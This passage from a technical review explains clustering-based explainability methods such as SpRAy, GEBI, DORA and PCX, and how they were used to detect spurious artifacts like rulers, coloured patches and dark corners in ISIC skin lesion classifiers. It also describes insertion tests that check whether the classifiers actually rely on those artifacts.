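The classifier in their experiment was a DenseNet121, a standard image network, with an AUC of 86.9%. Mikołajczyk and colleagues made the heatmaps with deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of LRP. Three versions of LRP gave similar results. They tried seven clustering algorithms, and spectral clustering and k-means worked best. To choose the number of clusters they used the elbow method, which means adding clusters until another one brings little improvement, and they settled on four:

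- dark lesions with a clear border
- strongly textured lesions with many visible structures
- images with round or rectangular black frames
- light lesions, often with a ruler, and some with a single hair or blue markings

The first two groups reflect the lesions themselves, as a doctor would hope. The other two gave the researchers reason to test black frames and rulers.

They also compared GEBI with simpler versions, keeping the preprocessing, the random seed and the number of clusters the same.

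| What they clustered | Result |
|---|---|
| Shrunken heatmaps (plain SpRAy) | Two large clusters, and two small ones of 14 and 4 images |
| Shrunken images | One large cluster, two small ones of 10 images and 1 image, and one empty cluster |
| Heatmaps reduced with Isomap | Four clusters of similar size, with black frames in all of them |
| Images reduced with Isomap | Four clusters, mostly sorted by colour |
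| Both, reduced with Isomap and joined (GEBI) | One cluster of black frames, and another with most of the rulers |

GEBI's clusters were the easiest to interpret, but the comparison favours GEBI less than it appears to. An analyst using SpRAy would open small, isolated clusters first, and Mikołajczyk and colleagues don't discuss what the 14 images or the 4 images had in common. They also judged the clusters by eye and didn't count how many of the frames or rulers each method had grouped together.

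Adding the images also has a drawback. Pictures with black frames look alike, so they can form a cluster even if the classifier ignores the frames. When the researchers used Isomap on heatmaps alone, the frames were scattered over all four clusters, and they came together only when the images were added. This suggests that the fr
ames clustered largely because the images looked alike. A GEBI cluster is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than a cluster of heatmaps alone, which makes the insertion test more important. In that test, black frames changed the predictions far more than rulers did.

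### Relevances from inside the network

Neither version of the list handles an artifact that moves around. For that, researchers use the latent relevances that LRP also produces.

The inner layers of an image network consist of channels. Each channel responds to certain patterns wherever they occur and outputs a small grid of values, one for each region of the image. LRP assigns a relevance to every cell of every grid, which gives $n \times m \times h \times w$ values for $n$ images and a layer with $m$ channels and grids of $h$ by $w$ cells. An analyst can cluster the images using all these values, as Anders and colleagues did, but the clustering then still depends on where the patterns occur in each image.

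Pooling removes them. Max-pooling keeps only the highest relevance in each grid:

$$r_{ic} = \max_{p} R_{icp}$$

Here $R_{icp}$ is the relevance of channel $c$ at position $p$ in image $i$. Suppose a channel responds to the tick marks on rulers and has a grid of only four cells. For a ruler at the lower right, its relevances might be (0, 0, 0, 6), and for one at the upper left (6, 0, 0, 0). The two grids don't overlap, but max-pooling turns both into 6, and averaging would turn both into 1.5. Averaging gives less weight to artifacts that cover less of the image.

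After pooling, each image has one number per channel. An invented example with four images and three channels shows what an analyst can do with the table:

| | Pigment channel | Border channel | Tick-mark channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, ruler at the bottom | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Image B, ruler on the left | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Image C, no ruler | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Image D, no ruler | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The usual measure for such lists is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the lengths of the two lists. It is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common:

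$$\cos(r_i, r_j) = \frac{\sum_c r_{ic} r_{jc}}{\lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert r_j \rVert}$$

Images A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and C and D have 0.98. The similarity between an image with a ruler and one without is never higher than 0.37. The two images with rulers are now similar even though the rulers lie on different sides. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the relevances, so they need no separate normalisation.

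Activations, the channels' ordinary outputs, would be simpler to collect than relevances, but they show only that a pattern is present, not how much it contributed to the prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on ordinary photographs. The researchers took groups of eight related animal classes and assigned held-out images to the class whose typical pattern was most likely. Their score for correct assignments was between 56% and 71% with LRP relevances, depending on the network, and between 28% and 40% with max-pooled activations. However, the typical patterns for activations were more stable when the researchers recomputed them on different parts of the data.

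The analyst must also pick a layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex patterns. Dreyer and colleagues generally got better scores from later layers, but a simple artifact such as a tint could be clearer in an earlier one.

### Clustering the channels instead of the images

An analyst can also compare the columns of the table of pooled relevances in the same way as the rows. Each column describes one channel by the images in which it was relevant, so the analyst can find unusual channels instead of unusual groups of images. In the example, the pigment and border channels have a similarity of 0.94, but the tick-mark channel has a similarity of only 0.27 with the pigment channel and 0.37 with the border channel.

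People usually find out what a channel responds to by looking at the images in which it received the most relevance. They can also restrict LRP's backward pass to that channel to produce a heatmap for it alone. In both cases, a person must be able to recognise the pattern.

Researchers were examining individual channels before SpRAy. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) reports that some channels responded to rulers, gel and reflections, and others to lesion borders and dark areas. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and warned that a response to a ruler doesn't establish that the ruler affects the diagnosis.

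Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, automated part of this search. Their method compares channels by activation in four steps:

1. For each channel, collect images that activate it strongly.
2. Measure how strongly the other channels respond to those images, which gives a list of numbers for each channel.
3. Calculate the distance between every two lists.
4. Plot the channels in two dimensions and inspect the ones that stand apart.

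For the first step, the analyst can divide a dataset $D$ into blocks $D_1, \dots, D_n$ and take the most activating image from each block. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of channel $i$ for image $x$, the image from block $t$ is

$$s_t^i = \arg\max_{x \in D_t} f_i(x)$$

With 10,000 images in blocks of 100, this gives 100 images per channel. Bykov and colleagues use several images because a single one can be misleading. In an ordinary photo classifier, they found that the image with the highest score for "Siberian husky" came from the dogsled class and scored high because it showed many dogs.

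The analyst can instead generate the images by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the channel responds strongly. This requires no dataset, which is DORA's main advantage. A hospital that buys a classifier may not have access to the training images, which would limit SpRAy's usefulness.

DORA has the same weakness as the 2018 study, since a channel that responds to rulers may contribute nothing to a melanoma prediction. Clustering channels by relevance avoids this problem but needs images. Both approaches also assume that several channels have similar functions. Pahde and colleagues note that this redundancy makes it possible to tell similar channels from dissimilar ones. One channel may also respond to several unrelated patterns, so an analyst may not be able to give it a single name.

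### The comparison on ISIC melanoma images

Pahde and colleagues applied four of these approaches to the same problem. They trained a ResNet50, another standard image network, on ISIC 2019 after adding a black circle to 20% of the melanoma images. The circle imitates the view through a microscope. When they added it to every test image, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, which shows that it relied on the circle. The images also contained their usual rulers, hairs and other artifacts.

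The researchers used only melanoma images and computed the heatmaps with LRP. They took the latent relevances and activations after the third of the network's four main blocks, where a ResNet50 has 1,024 channels.

When Pahde and colleagues clustered input heatmaps, images with the black circle formed a cluster, as expected for an artifact that always lies around the edge, but images with rulers did not. When they clustered max-pooled latent relevances, both groups formed clusters. They then marked the images from the ruler cluster on the plot of the input heatmaps and found them spread over the whole plot. This is the most direct evidence that pooling helps with an artifact that changes position.

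With latent relevances, the circle cluster contained more varied images, and Pahde and colleagues found a second cluster with a different type of black circle, which they hadn't inserted. Planting an artifact can therefore lead researchers to a natural one that resembles it.

In the DORA clustering of channels, the outliers responded to rulers and white hair. Clustering channels by relevance revealed rulers again and also a bluish tint. A tint has no outline, so it would be hard to recognise in a heatmap, which makes it a good example of what channel clustering can add. But doctors count a blue-white veil over a lesion as a sign of melanoma, so a dermatologist would have to check whether the channels respond to the colour of the whole picture or to the lesion.

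Comparing channels also makes it easier to compare diagnoses. Pahde and colleagues found that the classifier used exactly the same ruler channels for melanoma and benign keratosis. Clustering images one class at a time would show two separate groups of ruler images, without showing that both depend on the same part of the network.

In this experiment, only the circle had a known effect on the classifier. The researchers picked out the groups on two-dimensional plots, and they already knew that ISIC images contain rulers. An analyst who didn't know this might have more trouble naming the same clusters. The results also come from only one type of network. Pahde and colleagues found last-layer channels harder to interpret in vision transformers, a newer design, because the activations can be negative as well as positive, so a higher value doesn't simply mean more of a pattern.

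### Artifacts that are too common to stand apart

All the approaches so far encourage the analyst to look for outliers. This can fail when an artifact is common. If 60% of the melanoma images had a ruler, the images with rulers would form the main group, and those without would look unusual.

Pahde and colleagues saw this outside dermatology, in electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and endoscopy images. They added a constant signal to one second of the ECG for half the patients with a certain heart condition. Clustering by latent relevance put these recordings in a coherent group, but the group didn't stand apart from the rest. The same happened with a natural artifact in endoscopy, the insertion tube, which appears mainly in images without disease. Someone who opened every cluster would probably have found both artifacts, but someone who inspected only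 small, distant clusters would have missed them.

Dreyer and colleagues developed a method that also examines the ordinary predictions. They call it prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), and a prototype here is a typical pattern of relevances for one class. The procedure is:

1. Compute the latent relevances for all training images of a class.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
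3. Treat the centre of each cloud as a prototype, and show the images closest to it.
4. List the most relevant channels for each prototype and find out what they respond to.

If $\nu$ is the list of relevances for an image, the model for one class is

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu; \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cloud $i$ and $\Sigma_i$ describes its spread. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the share of the class that belongs to the cloud, and the weights add up to 1. An artifact in half of the images can have a prototype with a weight of 0.5, so it no longer has to be rare to be noticed.

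For example, with two clouds, the four images in the earlier table would give prototypes close to (1.5, 1.5, 5.5) for the images with rulers and (5.5, 3.5, 0) for the others. A new image with relevances (3, 2, 4) differs from the first by (1.5, 0.5, −1.5) and from the second by (−2.5, −1.5, 4). The squared distances are 4.75 and 24.5, so the new image belongs to the ruler prototype if both clouds have the same round shape. The second difference shows why, since this prediction relies much more on tick marks and less on pigment than the prediction for a typical image without a ruler.

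The logarithm of $p(\nu)$ measures how ordinary a prediction is. A low value means the image fits none of the prototypes, so PCX can also identify outliers. Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate both uses on the carton class of ImageNet. One prototype's most characteristic pattern was the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. The outliers included a group of cartons with cats inside, for which the network had used the cat as evidence of a carton. When the researchers allowed more prototypes, these images formed a separate prototype.

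In the ECG experiment, one PCX prototype covered half of the test recordings for the condition, exactly the share that had the added signal. For endoscopy, the images closest to one prototype all contained the insertion tube, although none of the prototype's main channels clearly responded to it. On ISIC, Pahde and colleagues found a prototype for the inserted black circle. In a classifier trained on the original images, they found a nevus prototype that relied on reddish skin. Deciding whether that is an artifact takes medical knowledge, because the redness is part of the patient's skin.

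PCX can also miss things that simpler clustering reveals. In chest X-rays, images with a pacemaker formed a clear outlying cluster by latent relevance, but PCX spread them over several prototypes. PCX also needs a lot of data. The spread $\Sigma_i$ includes a value for every pair of channels, so 1,024 channels require 524,800 different values, more than 20 times the number of images in ISIC 2019. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images, so the rarer skin diagnoses are difficult. The analyst also has to choose the number of prototypes, and using more makes the description of the class more detailed but less stable.

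### Sparse autoencoders

Channels that respond to several unrelated patterns cause trouble for every method that uses latent relevances. One possible remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given image. The aim is for each feature to stand for one pattern. If $x$ is the list of activations and $z$ the list of features, a common version is

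$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights $W$ and constants $b$ until the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.

Pahde and colleagues suggested in 2025 that sparse autoencoders could help find and remove artifacts, but left this to future work. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) show that sparse autoencoders can work for medical images in general. They applied them to foundation models, large networks that people reuse for many tasks. With 10 features, they kept up to 87.8% of the original performance, and a language model could describe specific features. Such descriptions could save an analyst much of the work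 of naming channels.

*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) gives an example of the clustering step from pathology, the study of tissue samples. It used autoencoders with eight times as many features as the model had activations, and about 64 features were active for each piece of an image. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ shows what one feature adds to the reconstruction, and a version of k-means grouped features with similar columns. The grouping was meant to make comparisons between models fair, because a model with more features has more chances to match a biological pattern by luck.

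An analyst could group the features of a skin lesion classifier in the same way and look for a group that responds to rulers. As with DORA, the groups would show what the network represents, but the analyst would still need relevances to find out which groups affect a diagnosis.

*S²COPE* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model on ISIC images. Without a list of artifacts, the system produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", which clearly refer to the coloured patches. These descriptions are much easier to understand than channels. However, they come from a separate model that processes the images, and artifacts that model can't describe could be missed. The classifier is also built on the same model, so the result doesn't show that the method can explain an ordinary skin lesion network.

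### Choosing what to cluster

An analyst looking for an unlisted artifact doesn't know in advance whether its position varies between images or how common it is. One backward pass of LRP produces both the input heatmap and the latent relevances, so trying several options takes little extra computation. Pooled latent relevances are probably the best starting point for dermoscopy, because rulers and patches can appear almost anywhere in the image. Input heatmaps are a useful second check for rims and borders.

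| Kind of artifact | What to cluster | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, such as a dark rim | Images, by input heatmap | The black circle formed a cluster in ISIC melanoma images |
| Same position as a feature of the lesion | Images, by heatmap and image together (GEBI) | Mainly an argument; the GEBI clusters were judged by eye |
| Changing position, such as a ruler | Images, by pooled latent relevance | Rulers formed a cluster, but were scattered with input heatmaps |
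| Colour tint | Channels, by relevance | A bluish tint stood apart for melanoma |
| Change in brightness | Images, by pooled latent relevance | Clear cluster in chest X-rays, where no channels stood apart |
| Present in a large share of the class | Images, by PCX prototype | Worked on ECGs and partly on endoscopy images |
| Unknown, with no training images available | Channels, by DORA with generated images | Designed for this case by Bykov and colleagues |

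## Artifacts that clustering brought to light in ISIC images

Researchers have found clusters of ISIC images that share coloured patches, rulers, dark corners, hairs or gel bubbles. They already knew about most of these artifacts, so the clusters mainly show that the method can recover them. Some of the artifacts in papers that use SpRAy weren't found by clustering, such as the coloured patches in the paper that introduced the separability score τ.

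### The patches in Anders and colleagues' analysis

Anders and colleagues (2020) took VGG-16, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on images from the ISIC 2019 challenge. The challenge's test images have no public labels, so the researchers held back 10% of the training images for testing. The network classified 82.15% of those correctly.

The paper calls the coloured patches band-aids and describes them as a known problem with the dataset, limited to the nevus category. It uses SpRAy to look for unknown artifacts in ImageNet, but its work on ISIC starts from the patches and tests whether the classifier can be stopped from using them. The paper therefore isn't evidence that clustering discovered the patches.

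Anders and colleagues found evidence that the network used the patches. They trained a CAV for the patches at the input, layer 4 and layer 10, then added each CAV to the activations of ISIC images and recorded the predicted probability of nevus. At layers 4 and 10, the average probability rose from 0.51 to 0.94. At the input, it fell to zero, probably because raw pixels are too complex for a single direction to represent a patch.

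Any feature that is common in nevi could have raised the probability, so the researchers also made heatmaps of the CAV itself. Some of the relevance lay on the nevus at layer 4, but almost all of it lay on the patch at layer 10. When they removed the layer 10 direction from the activations, the patches lost relevance and the lesions gained some. But these heatmaps cover only three example images, and the researchers changed activations rather than pictures. The experiment doesn't show how often the network would miss a melanoma with a patch beside it.

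### What the coloured patches are

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) calls the patches colour calibration charts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses several names for them, listing "band-aid", "plaster", "colorful patch" and "patch or band-aid" among the irrelevant features in ISIC images.

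The "coloured patches" and "colourful band-aids" are almost certainly the same kind of object. Nauta and colleagues describe elliptical, coloured patches near the edge of the image, beside benign lesions. They took their images and patch outlines from an earlier project by Rieger and colleagues on correcting classifiers. Pahde and colleagues cite the same project when they describe colourful band-aids in ISIC 2019.

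A third description comes from *Using Spatial Logic and Model Checking for Nevus Segmentation* (2020), which gives explicit rules for finding the patches. A blue patch, for example, must have a blue value above 150 that exceeds the red value by more than 30 and is also higher than the green value. There are similar rules for red and green patches. Skin and nevi can have these colours too, so a patch must also lie at the border of the image, cover no more than 40% of it, and have a compact shape. The measure of compactness is the Polsby-Popper score, which compares a shape's area $A$ with its perimeter $P$:

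$$\text{PP} = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2}$$

A circle scores 1, and a shape needs at least 0.5 to pass. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide passes with a score of about 0.84, but a strip ten times as long as it is wide, like a ruler, fails with about 0.26.

The object's purpose is less clear. It may have been a band-aid covering a wound or a calibration chart for correcting the photograph's colours. The purpose makes no difference to a classifier, which receives only the pixels, but knowing it could help trace the images to the people who took them.

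Nauta and colleagues give the best figures on how common the patches are. They downloaded 21,804 images from the ISIC archive:

| | With a patch | Without a patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 | 19,298 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 | 2,506 |

The patches appear in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A program that called an image benign only if it contained a patch would reach an AUC of about 73%. The correlation between patches and malignancy is −0.30, more than twice as strong as the −0.13 that Bissoto and colleagues reported for the 2,594 images they annotated. The same artifact can therefore be a weak clue in one selection of ISIC images and a strong one in another. The 46% may not hold for ISIC 2019, which is a different selection.

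The counts don't show which clinic or which patients the patches came from. A large contributor that photographed only harmless moles, and placed a patch beside many of them, would produce this pattern. Confirming this would require matching the images with patches to the archive's records of who supplied them.

### Patches, rulers and skin markers in Reveal to Revise

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) searched for artifacts in a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ISIC 2019. They clustered latent relevances with SpRAy and also used concept relevance propagation (CRP), the version of LRP that produces a heatmap for a single channel.

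With CRP, they found that the VGG-16 had channels for coloured patches, rulers and skin markers (surgical ink), all of which they call well known. They identified the rulers and skin markers by inspecting channels, and report a SpRAy cluster only for the patches. That cluster was an isolated group in a plot of training images, and they don't state its size or the diagnosis in the text.

To measure how much the network relied on each artifact, they needed to cut it out of some images and paste it into others. They did this by running LRP backwards from a CAV instead of from the diagnosis. If $a$ is the list of activations at a layer and $h$ is the CAV, the backward pass starts from

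$$R = a \circ h$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying matching entries. In the toy network from the first section, the image with a ruler has hidden activations (4, 3) and the ruler CAV is (0.6, 0.8), so the starting relevances are (2.4, 2.4). Passing these back with the basic LRP rule gives 1.0 to the lesion pixel and 3.8 to the ruler pixel. The ruler stands out, and a threshold turns the heatmap into a mask for cutting it out.

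For this step, the researchers used the fourth of the VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers for patches, the sixth for skin markers, and the last for rulers. A patch is mainly a colour, while a ruler has a more complex shape, which may explain the order.

Pahde and colleagues then trained the VGG-16 to ignore the artifacts one after another, starting with skin markers, then patches, then rulers. They retrained only the final layers and added a penalty whenever the output was sensitive to pixels inside the artifact's mask. The results for the VGG-16 were:

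| Artifact | Share of relevance on it, before | Share after all three corrections | Accuracy with it pasted in, before | Accuracy after all three corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 45.5% | 15.7% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| Ruler | 24.2% | 8.5% | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Skin marker | 18.4% | 14.6% | 71.8% | 72.4% |

Accuracy on the original test images was 80.1% before the corrections and 79.9% after. Pasting in any of the three artifacts lowered the original network's accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Part of that drop may come from the artifacts covering the lesion, as Pahde and colleagues warn. The corrections restored about 3 points for patches and rulers but less than 1 for skin markers, so the evidence that the network used an artifact is weakest for skin markers. The correction could also have failed for skin markers, since their share of the relevance hardly fell.

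The other two networks also depended on the patches. Pasting patches into images lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 83.3% to 76.8% and the EfficientNet-B0's from 85.4% to 80.1%. An artifact the researchers planted had a much larger effect. They added the words "Clever Hans" to 10% of the melanoma images and trained new networks. When they put the text on every test image, the VGG-16's accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 19.1%. Success at finding planted artifacts is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone would find natural ones.

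The patch cluster broke up after the researchers trained the network to ignore patches. The images hadn't changed, so the cluster must have depended on how the network used the patches. The breakup is better evidence of this than the cluster alone.

Training the network to ignore skin markers also reduced the share of relevance on patches from 45.5% to 35.0%, before the researchers had done anything about patches. They suggest that the network's features for the different artifacts overlap. A group of channels may therefore not correspond to a single artifact with a familiar name.

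### Dark corners, hairs and air pockets

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, relied on clustering more than the other groups did. They trained a ResNet50 to separate melanoma from benign lesions on the combined ISIC 2019 and 2020 data, and it reached an AUC of 86.36% on the ISIC 2020 test set. Their search for artifacts followed SpRAy, with these changes:

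- They used a random sample of the training images.
- They computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's channels by their influence on the output.
- They applied a Fourier transform to each heatmap and joined the result to the image.
- After naming the clusters by hand, they discarded those that didn't seem representative.

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Yan and colleagues added it to separate similar behaviours more clearly. It could also help with artifacts whose position varies between images, because shifting a pattern changes the position of the waves but barely changes their strength. An analyst who kept only the strengths could group heatmaps of rulers in different places, although the images attached to those heatmaps would still differ.

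The clusters showed dark corners, dark borders, hairs and air pockets in the gel for melanoma, and dark borders and rulers for benign lesions. The main text doesn't include cluster sizes, but Yan and colleagues later took 70 example images of each artifact from this analysis, so the clusters can't have been tiny.

They repeated the search on older data and found fewer artifacts:

| Training data | Artifacts in the clusters |
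|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | Dark corners, dark borders |
| ISIC 2017 | Dark corners, dark borders, hairs |
| ISIC 2019 and 2020 | Dark corners, dark borders, hairs, rulers, air pockets |
| SynthDerm (synthetic images) | Surgical markings |

SynthDerm is a useful check because its surgical markings are a confirmed source of bias. A VGG-16 trained on it classified every image correctly, and the clusters showed that the model relied heavily on the markings to predict melanoma.

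The ISIC clusters are harder to interpret. As with GEBI, the images themselves influence the clusters, so a cluster of images with dark corners is only weak evidence that the classifier uses the corners. Yan and colleagues also note that one could use a network trained only on ImageNet. Such a network has never learned to diagnose skin lesions, so its clusters could reveal patterns in the data but not a Clever Hans strategy in a skin lesion classifier.

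The rulers are also puzzling, because Yan and colleagues link them to benign predictions, while Pahde and colleagues describe them as more typical of malignant lesions. Both could be right, because the studies used different data and the link between a ruler and a diagnosis depends on who contributed the images. The rulers may also have had little effect on the predictions and formed a benign cluster because they were common among the benign images in the sample.

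Coloured patches are missing from the list, even though they occur in ISIC 2019 and Pahde and colleagues found a cluster of them. The patches may have been rare in the combined data or in the random sample, or they may have been in a cluster that the researchers discarded. Discarding clusters makes the results easier to read, but an unfamiliar artifact is probably one of the hardest things to recognise as representative.

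To study the effect of each artifact, Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 ISIC images divided into five parts, one for each artifact. In the part for dark corners, every melanoma in the training set has dark corners, so a network can learn to use them as a perfect shortcut. The team trained ordinary networks on each part, then versions in which a person supplied a rule such as "do not use dark corners" and the training penalised any reliance on the forbidden concept.

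| Artifact and class | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 62.2% |

The improvement was largest for dark corners. The ordinary network recognised only 23.5% of the melanomas in the dark-corner test set, compared with 85.0% with the rule. The experiment shows that a network will readily learn to use dark corners when they are a perfect clue to the diagnosis. In real ISIC data they are far from perfect, so the result doesn't support Yan and colleagues' broader suggestion that dark corners may be the main artifact limiting the accuracy of skin cancer classifiers. The experiment also doesn't test the ResNet50 whose heatmaps the researchers clustered, since all the ConfDerm results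 come from newly trained networks.

### More clusters from the 2025 experiment

Besides the ruler and black circle clusters described in the previous section, the 2025 paper by Pahde and colleagues reports a cluster of coloured patches. They found it in the latent relevances, and every image in it had a patch. When they clustered the channels of a ResNet50 trained to detect melanoma, they found a separate group of channels that focused on patches. The patches have formed a cluster in two studies, both from the same research group.

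The natural black circle in that experiment is more interesting because the researchers had inserted a different one. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which describes a method for measuring a network's reliance on several concepts together, gives an idea of how common such circles are. It excludes 795 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019 (about 3%) because they contain a natural microscope lens artifact. An artifact this rare can form a small outlying cluster and still be common enough to matter. The 795 images probably include those in Pahde and colleagues' second circle cluster, though neither paper makes the connection.

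A cluster rarely contains every image with the artifact, so its size is a poor estimate of how common the artifact is. Pahde and colleagues trained a concept activation vector (CAV) on images labelled as having a ruler and ranked the other images by their CAV scores. They inspected images around the 99th percentile of those labelled ruler-free and found rulers that the earlier labelling had missed. Repeating this process improves the labels and the CAV, and gives a better count of images with the artifact, which most of the clustering papers lack.

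### What came from clustering and what did not

Skin markers are the clearest example of an artifact that people noticed without clustering. Pahde and colleagues found channels for them but reported no cluster of ISIC images with skin markers. Yan and colleagues found a cluster of skin markers only in synthetic data. The most direct way to find ink is to look at the pictures, and the annotators for *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reviewed every image in the ISIC 2019 dataset and drew a mask around each mark. The ink could be black, purple, green, red or blue, and could lie on the skin, on hair or on the lesion. This variety may explain why ink doesn't easily form a cluster.

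Coloured patches and rulers formed clusters, but the researchers already knew about both. Yan and colleagues also found dark corners, hairs, rulers and air pockets through clustering, though Bissoto and colleagues had annotated all four by hand in 2020. With GEBI, black frames also formed a cluster, and an insertion test followed.

The natural black circle and the bluish tint are the strongest candidates for a discovery, because the researchers weren't looking for either. They are also among the least tested. Nobody has shown that the natural circle changes a diagnosis, and the tint may be a real sign of melanoma.

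| Artifact | How the researchers found it | Network | Class | Did they test reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | Known beforehand (Anders and colleagues) | VGG-16 | Nevus | Partly, by changing activations |
| Coloured patch | SpRAy cluster and channel inspection (Pahde and colleagues, 2023) | VGG-16 | Not given in the text | Yes, by pasting patches into images |
| Ruler, skin marker | Channel inspection (Pahde and colleagues, 2023) | VGG-16 | Not given in the text | Yes, with weaker evidence for skin markers |
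| Ruler | Cluster of latent relevances (Pahde and colleagues, 2025) | ResNet50 | Melanoma | No |
| Natural black circle | Cluster of latent relevances (Pahde and colleagues, 2025) | ResNet50 | Melanoma | Only for the inserted circle |
| Bluish tint | Cluster of channels (Pahde and colleagues, 2025) | ResNet50 | Melanoma | No |
| Dark corners, hairs, air pockets | Clusters of heatmaps and images (Yan and colleagues) | ResNet50 | Melanoma | Only in newly trained networks |
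| Rulers | Cluster of heatmaps and images (Yan and colleagues) | ResNet50 | Benign | Only in newly trained networks |
| Dark borders | Clusters of heatmaps and images (Yan and colleagues) | ResNet50 | Both | Only in newly trained networks, for benign lesions |

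## Testing whether the classifier uses a suspected artifact

A cluster of melanoma images with rulers is a reason to suspect that the classifier uses rulers. It doesn't establish that the classifier would diagnose the same lesions differently without the rulers, because a heatmap only divides up the score the network gave. If the cluster came from GEBI, GEBI may have grouped the images just because they look alike.

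The person who names the cluster can also pick the wrong feature. For example, images with a dark rim come from certain dermatoscopes, which may also produce a particular colour or sharpness, and the classifier could be using the colour or sharpness instead of the rim.

A suspected artifact may instead be a good reason for the diagnosis. In their 2025 paper, Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour can be clinically valid reasoning that the model rarely needs. The easiest check is to ask a dermatologist whether the feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but a dermatologist can't tell whether the classifier uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the image or the network and see whether the prediction changes.

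Anders and colleagues give a general formula for such tests. If $X^-$ is a set of images without the artifact, $h(x)$ is image $x$ with the artifact added, and $f$ is the classifier, its sensitivity to the artifact is

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

This is the average size of the change in the output. The same formula works for removal if the images contain the artifact and $h$ removes it. Adding an artifact is usually easier than removing one, because the pixels behind an opaque object can't be recovered.

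### Inserting frames, rulers and red circles

The last step of GEBI is an insertion test. Mikołajczyk and colleagues explain it with a classifier for cats and dogs. If a cluster shows dogs behind bars but no cluster shows cats behind bars, the classifier may be treating bars as evidence of a dog. To test this, one adds bars to every picture and measures how the predictions change.

Their own clusters had led them to suspect black frames and rulers. They tested each on 884 randomly selected images per condition. The frame was identical in every image, while the rulers varied slightly in size, angle and position. As a control, they also added a red circle at a random place on the skin or the lesion. Red circles don't occur in the ISIC archive, so the classifier couldn't have learned to link them with a diagnosis. Their effect is a rough estimate of how much predictions change when any foreign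 object appears.

The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Added object | Average, benign lesions | Largest, benign lesions | Average, malignant lesions | Largest, malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.04 | 63.66 | 30.77 | 62.43 |
| Ruler | 1.23 | 19.91 | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Red circle | 1.50 | 12.78 | 2.27 | 15.51 |

Adding the black frame raised the number of benign lesions that the classifier labelled malignant from 31 to 228 out of 884, so 197 of them (22.29%) switched.

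The average change was larger than the share that switched because most benign lesions started with a low probability of malignancy. A lesion that goes from 10% to 42% rises 32 points but stays below the 50% cut-off. Reporting both figures helps because the average depends less on the cut-off, while the number of switches is closer to what matters for patients.

On average, rulers changed the predictions slightly less than red circles did. The test therefore supported the suspicion about black frames but gave little support to the one about rulers. The classifier may still use rulers, because their largest effects on single images were bigger than those of the circles. They also switched a few predictions from malignant to benign. If rulers raise some predictions and lower others, a signed average will be close to zero.

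The red circle was also an imperfect baseline. Some circles lay on the lesion, and adding a circle switched the classifier's prediction from benign to malignant for about 1.5% of images. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that the circle may resemble the dots and blobs that doctors look for in melanoma. If so, the baseline is too high and could hide a small effect of rulers.

A black frame changes many more pixels than a small circle, so part of the 32 points could come from covering so much of the picture. A frame of the same shape filled with skin colour would have been a better comparison.

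Even with that control, an insertion test only measures how sensitive the classifier is to an object. This sensitivity is a Clever Hans strategy only if frames are more common with malignant lesions in the training data, so that using them leads to correct predictions there. Either way, it is a problem for a clinic whose dermatoscope produces black frames.

### Pasting coloured patches in and painting them out

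Nauta and colleagues tested whether a classifier used the coloured patches, which appeared only in their benign images. They trained a VGG-16 on 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. They counted a lesion as classified malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy was above 0.4, a cut-off they chose to miss fewer cancers.

For the insertion test, patches were cut from benign images and pasted into malignant ones. The resulting images were then inspected, and those in which the patch overlapped the lesion were discarded, leaving 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

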